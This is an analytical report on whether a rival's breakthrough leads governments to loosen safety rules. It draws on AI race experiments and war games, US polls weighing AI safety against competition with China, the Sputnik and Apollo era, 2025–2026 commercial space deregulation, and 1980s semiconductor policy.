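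The tendency of laggards to take more risk is less reliable outside the laboratory. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* examines professional teams with clear incentives and finds no evidence that the side behind takes more risk in the final stage. Even in the laboratory, some contestants who fall far behind stop trying, much as the weakest states do in the model of Stafford and colleagues. Falling behind therefore does not always lead competitors to take more risk.

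Knowledge about competitors can matter as much as competition itself. In *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024), participants could gather information that made a task less risky. When they knew nothing about their peers, those competing for rewards sometimes gathered more evidence than those who were not. When they could see how their peers were doing, competition was associated with more risk-taking. This agrees with the race models in which public knowledge of capabilities makes competitors less careful. The study fits less well with the copying in the simulated AI race, because participants who saw only their peers' strategies did not imitate them.

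### Role-play with governments at the table

Role-play exercises include governments, unlike these experiments, but give the experimenter much less control. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. They choose policies and research projects in turns, and may keep some of them secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

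When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to delay. No team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI risk. However, the game was nearly over by then, and nobody had to live with the result. Some teams agreed to pause earlier, and those games often ended better.

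The government teams mostly reacted to problems caused by products already in use. Some took strong safety measures early and then turned to other goals. In quite a few games, American companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources or favorable policy. Toward the end of games, governments often tried to nationalize the leading companies or form partnerships with them. This looks like the mixed response described earlier, in which governments bargain over rules while seeking more control over what companies release. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count how often governments loosened safety rules, or check whether they did so after a rival's advance.

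The game's design also shaped these results. Its creators made companies race ahead unless governments act early, so slow regulation is partly an assumption of the game. The facilitators had helped design the game, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Players were mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans. The teams playing China tended to take safety seriously and act consistently, but this is better evidence of how Western players imagine Chinese officials than of how those officials would behave.

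RAND ran an exercise that opens with something much closer to a Sputnik moment. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants advising the US president learned from intelligence agencies that China had begun a $200 billion program to build AGI within twelve months. They then heard that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. Over six runs, participants often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data.

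A government can respond to the race by speeding up power plant permits without changing its safety requirements for testing AI models, and the summary of the exercise mentions no proposal to cut those requirements. The participants also disagreed about how to respond to the same news, apparently depending on what they already feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to accelerate American progress or counter China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

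### From players to governments

The finding that participants copy their opponents is the one most likely to carry over to real governments. People also tend to match their opponents' behavior in other repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. If officials behave the same way, they could loosen their safety rules more in response to a rival government dropping its own than to that country's companies releasing a better model.

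But the players in the AI race were individuals competing for £2, with two minutes for each decision. Governments have far more to lose, and ministries, courts and voters slow them down. Like most of the race models, the experiment also had no regulator, so nobody could write, enforce or repeal a rule. The players also couldn't spend more money on the race, an option RAND's participants often recommended.

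A setback also harmed only the winner, which lost its earnings, whereas governments regulate AI largely because a developer's mistakes can hurt other people. It is unclear whether this difference would make governments more or less cautious than the players. A government that expects blame for an accident at home might be more cautious, but one that expects a foreign rival to cause a global disaster anyway might see little point in holding back its own companies.

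The experiment also had no equivalent of sudden news. The gap between players could change by at most half a step in a round, and both players always knew its size. A government that learns of a foreign breakthrough may have to revise its view of the race overnight, on evidence it can't easily check. And since every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Unsafe paid more in every round even without the final prize, so some participants might have chosen it just for the extra money each round.

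RAND's scenario includes the sudden news, but Predd and colleagues describe no comparison group that faced the same decisions without it. Such a comparison looks feasible. According to Rich Girven, RAND ran 52 sessions of about two hours each across nine scenarios in roughly a year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations. Researchers could give groups of former officials a draft testing law to amend, and tell a randomly chosen half of the groups that a Chinese company had just overtaken the American leader. A third set of groups could hear that an American company had made the same advance, which would help separate fear of the rival from fear of the technology.

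## Surveys on safety rules and competition with China

Surveys provide little evidence that voters want their government to loosen AI safety rules after a rival's advance, at least in the United States, where pollsters have asked about it most. Many Americans want their country to lead in AI, but when asked to choose between safety rules and speed, more of them choose the rules, usually by a wide margin. Warnings about China can shrink that margin. There is much less survey evidence on how opinion changes in the weeks after a breakthrough.

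### The 2018 arms race experiment

In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and randomly varied what they read about AI competition with China. As they describe in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. A control group read nothing more. Each of the others read a short news article with one of three messages:

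- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then gave their views on two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if it lost some of its advantages as a result.

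The call to stay ahead of China did little to change either answer. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. But the control group had also just read about an arms race, so the call to stay ahead may have added little. The questions were about weapons and diplomacy, not rules for American developers.

On average, participants weakly agreed both that they wanted more military AI and that they wanted cooperation. The two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of -0.05.

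### Wanting both the lead and the rules

Later polls show much the same combination. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025. On a scale with a maximum of 10, 72 percent gave at least a 6 for how important it was that the United States be the world leader in AI, and the same share gave at least a 6 for how concerned they would be if China led. RAND concludes that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a race. That may be so, but neither question mentioned safety rules, so the answers can't show how much safety regulation people would give up to win.

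Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey that asked about both safety rules and competition with other countries. In the survey, 79 percent of adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Since 79 and 80 add up to 159, at least 59 percent of adults must have held both views.

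In a survey on April 3–7, 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and the country's lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules, even if this might mean giving up the lead. It gives no percentages for that choice, so the size of the majority is unclear. Republicans were less favorable toward regulation than Democrats, though more Republicans supported it than opposed it. An earlier Change Research survey, of 1,741 voters on February 5–18, helps explain the caution. Seventy percent expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and of those, 43 percent expected the change to be negative and 25 percent positive.

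A poll that Semafor covered in March 2026 is weaker evidence, although its headline finding sounds similar. It found more support for AI guardrails and copyright protection than for the view that America must lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The poll compared the popularity of separate ideas, so it doesn't show which one people would give up for the other. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members feel threatened by AI, commissioned the poll.

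Americans also support controls aimed at rival countries. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters (*AI Toplines*, 2026), 64 percent supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16 percent opposed them. In the same poll, 65 percent supported a formal safety review of the most advanced models, and 19 percent opposed it. Tightening both kinds of rule would therefore be closer to public opinion than loosening safety rules to develop AI faster. The institute campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, but its question on the review included the argument that it could slow innovation.

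### How wording moves the answer

Several other polls worded the choice between caution and speed in different ways. Fox News asked one version in December 2025 (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*) and another in May 2026 (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked which of two risks was bigger. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people twice in an undated survey, before and after they considered the prospect of China leading the world in AI.

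| Poll | The choice | Rules or caution | Speed or the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Balara, May 2026 | Protect the public, or promote innovation | 80% | 19% |
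| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Review advanced models before release, or avoid new reviews and help American companies move quickly | 69% | 19% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | The bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict rules that might let countries like China lead | 43% | 33% |
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | Limit rapid AI development, or allow it | 66% | 19% |
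| America's New Majority Project, second answer | The same choice, after considering a Chinese lead | 50% | 33% |

Simply mentioning a competitor seems to make little difference to people's answers. The two Fox polls produced almost the same split, though only the first named China. The AI Policy Institute's poll allows a closer comparison because the same people answered both versions. Safety review was preferred by 69 percent when the question described the case for speed as staying ahead of foreign competitors, and by 68 percent when it described the case as avoiding red tape and slow innovation.

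However, the first version listed dangers a review might catch, such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, but no danger from falling behind. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight wordings in the poll (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

Support for caution was much lower in the Napolitan poll, where the question presented a Chinese lead as a possible result of regulation, but the mention of China may not be the reason. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a question only about whether federal AI regulation would go too far or not far enough. In response, 41 percent said not far enough and 27 percent said too far, a gap of 14 points compared with Napolitan's 10. Words such as "strict" and "government regulations" may account for some of the difference from the other polls.

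The best evidence that the China argument can change minds comes from a survey by America's New Majority Project. After people considered a Chinese lead, support for rapid development rose by 14 points and support for limits fell by 16. No comparison group answered twice without hearing about China, so repeating the question could have caused some of the shift. Half still wanted limits after the warning. If a breakthrough affects voters in this way, it probably does so by making them think that safety rules would give China the lead, and they could know that China has a good model without believing that.

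Trump voters are also divided over AI safety, which national figures don't show. According to *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), 54 percent of Trump voters outside the MAGA movement put safe, well-regulated AI first, even if that meant China developed faster. MAGA Trump voters split evenly, 42 to 42. A Republican president who listens mainly to the most loyal supporters would therefore hear much less demand for safety rules than one who follows national polls.

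### A seven-country conjoint experiment

A poll question that sets safety against speed tells people exactly which trade-off the pollster has in mind. A conjoint experiment is less direct. People choose repeatedly between packages whose features vary at random, and researchers work out how much each feature affected the choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in seven countries. It worked as follows:

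1. Each participant saw two proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.
2. The participant chose one proposal and rated both.
3. The participant repeated this for nine pairs in all, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.
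4. The researchers compared how often people chose proposals with each feature.

Because the features vary at random, proposals that aim at safety are otherwise the same, on average, as those that aim at innovation. Any difference in how often people choose them is therefore an effect of the aim. Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that aim at safety about 56 percent of the time and those that aim at innovation about 44 percent, a difference of 12.5 percentage points.

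That looks small beside Gallup's 80 to 9, partly because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. The result implies that when the aims differed, people picked the safety proposal about 61 percent of the time. The last column of the table gives the same estimate for each country.

| Country | Effect of a safety aim, in percentage points | Implied share choosing safety when the aims differed |
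|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% |
| India | 3.0 | 53% |
| China | 1.3 | 51% |

The effects in India and China fall just short of statistical significance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there may care more about technology-driven growth. China's status as one of the two leading AI powers doesn't explain its result by itself, since Americans clearly preferred safety.

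The results from China also show how much the form of a question matters. Chinese participants agreed more strongly than those in any other country surveyed that AI needs regulation, averaging 5.59 on a 7-point scale, but they showed the weakest preference for regulation aimed at safety. They also rated all the proposals higher than participants elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg think this reflects how Chinese participants use rating scales.

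The experiment never mentioned a rival. Participants could have taken "innovation" to mean better medicine as easily as beating China, so the results don't show how any of these publics would react to a foreign breakthrough. Competition may be more visible in the answers about whether regulation should be national or international. Chinese participants preferred national regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international regulation.

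### Before and after DeepSeek and Kimi K3

These polls can't show whether the release of two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, changed what voters wanted. None of the polls has results for the same question about safety rules and competition from shortly before and shortly after either release.

Polls from before and after the DeepSeek release show no collapse in support for caution. In June 2024, as TIME reported, the AI Policy Institute found that 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. The institute's June 2026 poll found 69 percent support for safety review, but on a different question, so the two figures don't show a trend. Both that poll and the institute's toplines of January 22, 2025, days before the DeepSeek app topped American download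 charts, include a question on which approach to regulation people preferred. However, too much else happened in the 17 months between them to attribute any change to DeepSeek.

Change Research found majority support for stricter rules in both March 2025 and April 2026. Both surveys came after DeepSeek, and the drawback named in the question changed from making American companies less competitive to giving up the lead to China. Gallup repeated its wider survey in June 2026, but the summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), gives no new result for the choice between rules and speed.

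The public may also have paid less attention to DeepSeek than politicians did. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, surveyed 2,076 registered voters on February 13–15, 2025. It found that 57 percent had never heard of DeepSeek, so those voters were very unlikely to have been pressing Congress to respond to it. But after reading that China's latest models were on par with American ones, 47 percent of respondents said that China's advances threatened national security, 30 percent chose a threat to the economy, and 23 percent were not concerned.

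Many Americans already doubted their country's lead in AI before DeepSeek. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that 52 percent of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or best in the world, while 46 percent of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (June 2026) reported that 36 percent of 3,488 adults thought China was more advanced, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure.

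Pew also asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. It found that 43 percent said extremely or very important and another 34 percent said "somewhat important". People in the second group might well rate its importance 6 or 7 out of 10, so the 43 percent doesn't mean that enthusiasm had fallen since RAND's 72 percent a year earlier.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, is the closest thing to a repeated poll for Kimi K3. It asked the same core questions in February–March and again from June 16 to July 19, so the second round mixes answers from June with answers from July, the month of the release. A single YouGov poll from late July found that 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. The 2 percent figure should have been higher if Kimi K3 had made many voters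 want to speed up.

### Voters and officials

The officials who write the rules may see the choice differently from voters. Lundgren and Tallberg offer an indirect clue by comparing 1,632 participants who had high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 who had none of these. In the first group, the effect of a safety aim was 8.5 percentage points weaker, and the preference for rules written by governments rather than technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. This comparison was exploratory, and most of these people were presumably not officials. If officials share the first group's outlook, they would be less inclined than most voters to put safety before innovation, but also less willing to let technology firms write the rules.

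## Space: Sputnik, Apollo and the new rivalry with China

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on October 4, 1957. Commentators compared DeepSeek's R1 to Sputnik, but the original episode gives little support to the claim that a rival's breakthrough changes safety rules. The US government responded with new agencies, a great deal of money and, after the next big Soviet success, a deadline for reaching the Moon. It changed little safety law, mainly because little existed. Both countries took risks to win the space race, but mostly through decisions about engineering and testing.

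### After Sputnik

President Dwight Eisenhower did not feel overtaken. Within a week he told reporters that the satellite had not made him any more worried about national security. Congress and the newspapers were far more alarmed, especially after a much heavier Sputnik carried a dog into orbit in November and the first American attempt at a satellite exploded on the launch pad in December. Over the following year the government made several large changes:

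- In November 1957 Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his full-time science adviser.
- In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, to fund ambitious military research.
- In July 1958 Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, the civilian space agency.
- In September 1958 he signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided roughly $1 billion over four years for student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages.

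All four came after the shock, and politicians openly cited Soviet progress as a reason for them. The evidence is more mixed on the third check, ruling out other causes. Members of Congress had been working on federal student aid before October 1957, so Sputnik probably sped up the education law and shifted its focus toward science. NASA's creation in 1958 is much harder to imagine without Sputnik.

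None of this loosened a safety rule. Companies built rockets mostly for the armed forces, which launched them from their own ranges, where military procedure let an officer destroy a rocket that strayed off course. Congress did not set up a licensing system for private launches until 1984. The law that created NASA listed safer and faster vehicles among its aims but set no standard for either. Its opening policy, which House Science Committee Democrats (2025) quoted in a letter to the agency, was that space activities "should be devoted to peaceful purposes for the benefit of all mankind". Because there was so little safety law to loosen, Sputnik is poor evidence on whether shocks loosen or tighten regulation, though it is much better evidence that they can quickly produce money and institutions.

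Aviation, the nearest field that did have safety laws, became more strictly regulated. In August 1958, less than a month after signing the NASA law, Eisenhower signed a law giving a new Federal Aviation Agency (now the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA) broad power over air safety and air traffic. A run of midair collisions, including one over the Grand Canyon in 1956 that killed 128 people, had prompted the law. Fear of the Soviet Union had evidently not turned Congress against safety rules in general.

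### The missile gap

A modified long-range missile had carried Sputnik into orbit, which also suggested that Soviet missiles could reach American cities. In 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles within a few years if it made an intense effort. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Less than three weeks after he took office, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and by September 1961 satellite photographs had largely confirmed this. The Soviet Union actually had four such missiles that year, as Emery-Xu and colleagues report.

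The United States kept building anyway, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000 long-range missiles. The false alarm helps explain why the buildup began so urgently, but not why it continued for years after officials knew the truth. The armed services wanted the missiles, and Kennedy had promised voters a stronger defense.

The fear of Soviet missiles also changed how the Air Force handled nuclear weapons. Commanders worried that a surprise attack would destroy their bombers on the ground, so they began keeping some in the air, loaded with hydrogen bombs. One bomber broke up over North Carolina in January 1961 and dropped two bombs, neither of which produced a nuclear explosion. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium, and the Air Force then ended the flights.

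This is the clearest case from the missile gap of people accepting more danger out of fear of a rival, but the causes are mixed. Planners had worried about bombers being attacked on the ground before Sputnik, and the Soviet Union did later build a large missile force. Some controls on nuclear weapons also tightened. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks that required a code for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

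### Gagarin and the Moon deadline

The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on April 12, 1961. Eight days later, Kennedy sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson a memo asking whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union to some dramatic goal in space. On May 25, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA's annual budget rose from less than $1 billion in 1961 to more than $5 billion in 1965.

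The evidence of Kennedy's motive is unusually good because he wrote the memo before the decision and not for the public. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, he also told NASA's head, James Webb, that he was not that interested in space and that the point was to reach the Moon before the Russians. The decision had another cause besides Gagarin's flight. A failed American-backed invasion of Cuba had embarrassed Kennedy that same month, April 1961, and he badly needed a success.

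The deadline loosened no regulation, since NASA both ran the missions and set their safety standards, but it did change how the agency tested its rockets. In 1963 two NASA officials privately put the chance of a landing within the decade at about one in ten. George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, then ordered "all-up" testing, in which the Saturn V rocket would fly with every stage working on its first launch. Engineers had expected to add the stages one at a time over several flights. Mueller cut the number of tests because of the schedule, but this did not necessarily make the rocket less safe. Its first flight carried no crew, and it succeeded.

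### What went wrong on Apollo 1

On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died when fire swept through their Apollo spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA's review board reported in April that it could not identify the exact source of the fire, though it thought an electrical fault most likely. The board found that the fire was deadly because pure oxygen filled the sealed cabin at slightly above normal air pressure and there was flammable material throughout. The inner hatch opened inward, and the crew needed at least 90 seconds to get out. Because the rocket held no fuel, NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, and no emergency crew stood ready for a fire.

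The board also found poor workmanship and weak management. The contractor, North American Aviation, delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to be made, and engineers issued another 623 change orders afterward. NASA already knew the company was struggling, because in late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo program, had led a review that sharply criticized it for delays, rising costs and poor quality. Congress learned of the review only after the fire.

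Those late changes suggest haste, and the flight director Gene Kranz recalled in his memoir telling his staff soon after the fire that they had been too "gung ho" about the schedule. But the board's formal findings focus on design, workmanship and procedure, and the deadline can't explain all of those problems. NASA had chosen pure oxygen years earlier because it was lighter and simpler than a mixture of gases, and had flown every previous American crew in it without a fatal fire. That record made the danger easy to overlook. The race probably contributed to the accident, through a deadline set six years earlier, but it was one cause among several.

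NASA flew no crew for more than 20 months after the fire. It fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material, and filled the cabin on the launch pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. Congress also set up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which still reports on NASA's safety to Congress and the agency's head, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*. The accident made spaceflight safety stricter even though the race continued and the deadline hadn't changed.

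Rivalry still influenced NASA's choices after that. In August 1968 its managers began planning to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December, on only the third flight of the Saturn V, even though the second had suffered serious engine failures. Intelligence reports suggested that the Soviet Union might soon send its own crew around the Moon. But the lunar lander was late, and NASA would have lost months waiting for it if it had kept to the original plan, so its managers might have made the same choice without a rival.

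### Soviet accidents

The Soviet record has clearer examples of haste. In October 1960 engineers were preparing the first launch of the R-16, a long-range missile that the military badly needed because the Soviet Union was behind, although Americans believed otherwise. They found faults after fueling it. Safe practice was to drain the propellants before making repairs, but Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, wanted a launch before the anniversary of the Revolution in November, and the crew repaired the missile while it was still fueled. An engine ignited as they worked, killing Nedelin and dozens of others. Some estimates of the deaths exceed 100. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash.

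Voskhod 1 is the clearest case in the space race of a country removing safety equipment to stay ahead. In October 1964 the Soviet Union flew three men in this spacecraft, a modified version of Gagarin's one-seater, before the United States flew a crew in its two-man Gemini. The designers left out the spacesuits and ejection seats to fit the three men in. The crew returned safely, which may be why fewer people remember this flight than the disasters.

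The Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 in April 1967, less than three months after the Apollo fire. Ten Gemini crews had flown since the last Soviet crew. Three uncrewed Soyuz attempts had all gone wrong, and May Day was approaching. Vladimir Komarov took off anyway and died when his parachutes failed. The Soviet Union then flew no crew for 18 months.

Secrecy may have made these accidents less useful as lessons. In March 1961 the trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko died after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber, and Soviet authorities kept the accident secret for about 25 years. Publicity might not have saved the Apollo 1 crew, though, because American laboratories had also had oxygen fires before 1967 and NASA had not drawn the lesson from those.

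### Rules that tightened during the race

In April 1964 an American navigation satellite failed to reach orbit. It carried SNAP-9A, a generator powered by the heat of decaying plutonium. The generator burned up on the way down, as its designers had intended, and spread about a kilogram of plutonium through the upper atmosphere. Officials had reviewed nuclear-powered launches case by case since 1961. After the failure the United States began designing generators to survive the fall intact, and the reviews gradually became a standing interagency system. When another launch failed in May 1968, engineers recovered the generator from the seabed off California with its fuel still sealed inside. The 1964 accident explains this tightening well without any reference to Soviet progress.

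The Outer Space Treaty is different because rivalry was part of the reason for it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened it for signature on January 27, 1967, the day of the Apollo fire. It bans nuclear weapons from orbit and makes governments responsible for authorizing and supervising what their companies do in space. Each superpower feared what the other might put in orbit or claim on the Moon, and a treaty could bind both, which a domestic safety rule cannot. No single Soviet success explains its timing. The two governments had already banned nuclear tests in space in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and years of public alarm about fallout.

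### The 2025 order on commercial space

By 2025 the United States had a substantial body of launch law that it could loosen. In an executive order of August 13, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (White House, 2025), President Donald Trump told the transportation secretary to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews for launch licenses. He also ordered a review of Part 450, the FAA's safety rules for launch and reentry.

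Most of what followed was still at the proposal stage in early December 2026:

- In July the FAA proposed waiving requirements of 13 laws, including the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Air Act. Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, points out that the waivers would cover whole classes of licenses instead of individual cases.
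- In October it proposed five changes to licensing, which the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions to Accelerate Commercial* describes. Companies could combine three safety analyses in one submission, for example.
- In November it proposed letting operators switch off a rocket's abort system during parts of a flight, as Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. Operators could also take account of a spacecraft breaking apart when they estimate how many people an uncontrolled return might hurt.
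- On December 7, according to Novelly (2026), in *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs*, the department was due to propose leaving launch company staff out of a required assessment of the harm that falling debris could do. Another proposal would exempt some launches from ground safety requirements.

The only final rule in the November package made minor technical corrections. The FAA had also moved all licensing to Part 450 in March 2026, but the deadline for that move was set before the order. The agency plans a broader overhaul for 2027.

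The environmental waivers would cut protections heavily, but mostly those for wildlife, water and historic sites rather than for people under a rocket's path. The FAA (2026) proposes to waive only requirements it considers unnecessary for public health and safety, and had received 10,153 comments on the proposal by August 7. Environmental groups dispute the FAA's judgment. PEER's *Groups Demand FAA Reject Rule Waiving Environmental Requirements for Commercial Rocket Launches* (2026) counts public health among the things the 13 laws protect.

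The November and December proposals concern safety more directly. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy maintains that they don't compromise it, and some may just remove duplicated paperwork. But leaving a company's own workers out of an assessment protects fewer people, regardless of the effect on speed. If the FAA adopts that change, it will have loosened a safety rule in the sense used here.

### Was China the reason?

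Trump's order refers only to "our adversaries" and does not mention China or its plan to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Enables Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (2025), warns that the United States could lose its competitive edge. But it puts more weight on the cost of permits and on the advantage that complicated rules give to established companies. It also presents the order as the latest in a series of deregulatory measures, many of them unrelated to space.

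In September 2026 the US Department of Transportation set up a task force to secure American dominance "in the race against China", according to its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches New SPACE Task Force to Unleash Commercial Space* (2026). The announcement credits the United States with 217 of the world's 329 commercial launches in 2025. With two-thirds of the market, the country is trying to keep a lead, whereas in 1957 Americans thought they had fallen behind.

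Officials also justify the changes by citing expected growth, but their forecasts differ widely. In July 2026 the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Move to Streamline Commercial* (2026) projected 507 licensed operations in 2036. By September the department expected 10,000 a year by 2035. The existing licensing system might cope with 507 operations a year, but almost certainly not with 10,000.

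The push to simplify launch rules is also much older than the order. When the FAA (2019) proposed Part 450, it cited a directive on streamlining that Trump had issued in May 2018. Part 450 was supposed to make licensing easier, but by August 2025 the industry and Congress had "roundly decried" it, according to Astronomy's *Commercial spaceflight receives boost with Trump order* (2025). The order therefore does badly on all three checks as a response to Chinese progress, because most of the rules have yet to change, its stated reasons are different, and both the president and the industry had wanted easier licensing for years. It also did not follow any sudden Chinese success.

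Competition with China has been a much more explicit motive in NASA's own Moon program. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, three weeks after the order, former NASA head Jim Bridenstine said Americans were "highly unlikely" to land before China. Duffy, who was then also running NASA, responded the next day. He promised staff that the United States would win safely, but added that "sometimes we can let safety be the enemy of making progress," according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Duffy*.

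No official is likely to state the trade-off more frankly, but the statement expressed an attitude and was not yet a decision. The following month Duffy invited other companies to compete for the lunar lander because SpaceX was behind schedule. According to Scientific American's *NASA's Moon Race Looks like a Losing Bet*, he said that he and the president wanted a landing within Trump's term. Trump's December order, the White House's *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (2025), set 2028 as the target, again without naming China. Because that date suits both the election calendar and a race with China, we can't tell from the deadline alone which of them led to it.

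In February 2026 the safety panel that Congress created after Apollo 1 judged the planned Moon landing mission, Artemis III, to be high risk. It objected to how many things NASA would be trying for the first time, including refueling the lander in space, and warned against letting schedule pressure override "prudent risk reduction". NASA soon moved the landing from Artemis III to the next mission, still aiming for 2028, according to *NASA's own safety watchdog says moon landing plan is too risky* (2026). The panel had raised many of the same concerns in earlier years, and the lander was late anyway, so the panel's warning may not have caused the change.

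## Semiconductors: Japan in the 1980s and China since 2022

After Sputnik, the United States had little safety law to loosen. Chipmakers are subject to many more rules, on antitrust, trade, foreign investment and pollution. Americans have twice feared losing their lead in chips, to Japan in the 1980s and to China in the 2020s. Both times the government mostly tightened controls aimed at the rival country, though it has loosened some of those on China since 2025. It also eased domestic rules on joint research and environmental review.

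### Japan's gains in memory chips

In the late 1970s the Japanese government brought competing companies together to develop denser chips through the VLSI program. Japanese companies' share of the market for the most common memory chips then rose from 5 percent to 90 percent in four years, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Fairchild Deal* (1987). In 1985 the five largest American chipmakers lost $343 million, partly because of a worldwide chip glut, after earning $1.3 billion the year before. The decline took years, so the response can't be measured from a single date, as it can with Sputnik.

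American companies that did research together risked antitrust suits, in which a successful plaintiff could collect three times its actual losses. The National Cooperative Research Act, which President Reagan signed on October 11, 1984, reduced that risk. The Act required courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition, as Wright explains in *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*. A venture that registered with the government would owe only actual damages if it lost, and a plaintiff who lost might have to pay the venture's legal fees.

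The House first passed its version by 417 to 0 and the Senate by 97 to 0. Members of both chambers pointed out that Japan allowed its companies to do research together, and Japan's success probably helped the bill pass. But a federal advisory committee had considered an exemption in 1979, and the act also covered industries such as steel and pharmaceuticals. The change was modest, and its sponsors insisted that they were only clarifying the law. Easing antitrust law did not make any chip or factory less safe, because antitrust law protects customers and competitors from collusion.

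Rules protecting people from the hazards of chipmaking became stricter in the same years. In late 1981, Fairchild Semiconductor discovered that a tank at its San Jose plant had leaked solvents into the groundwater and contaminated a drinking-water well. Leaks like this one led California to regulate underground chemical tanks in 1983, and Congress set up a national program the next year. Neither legislature exempted chipmakers to help them compete with Japan.

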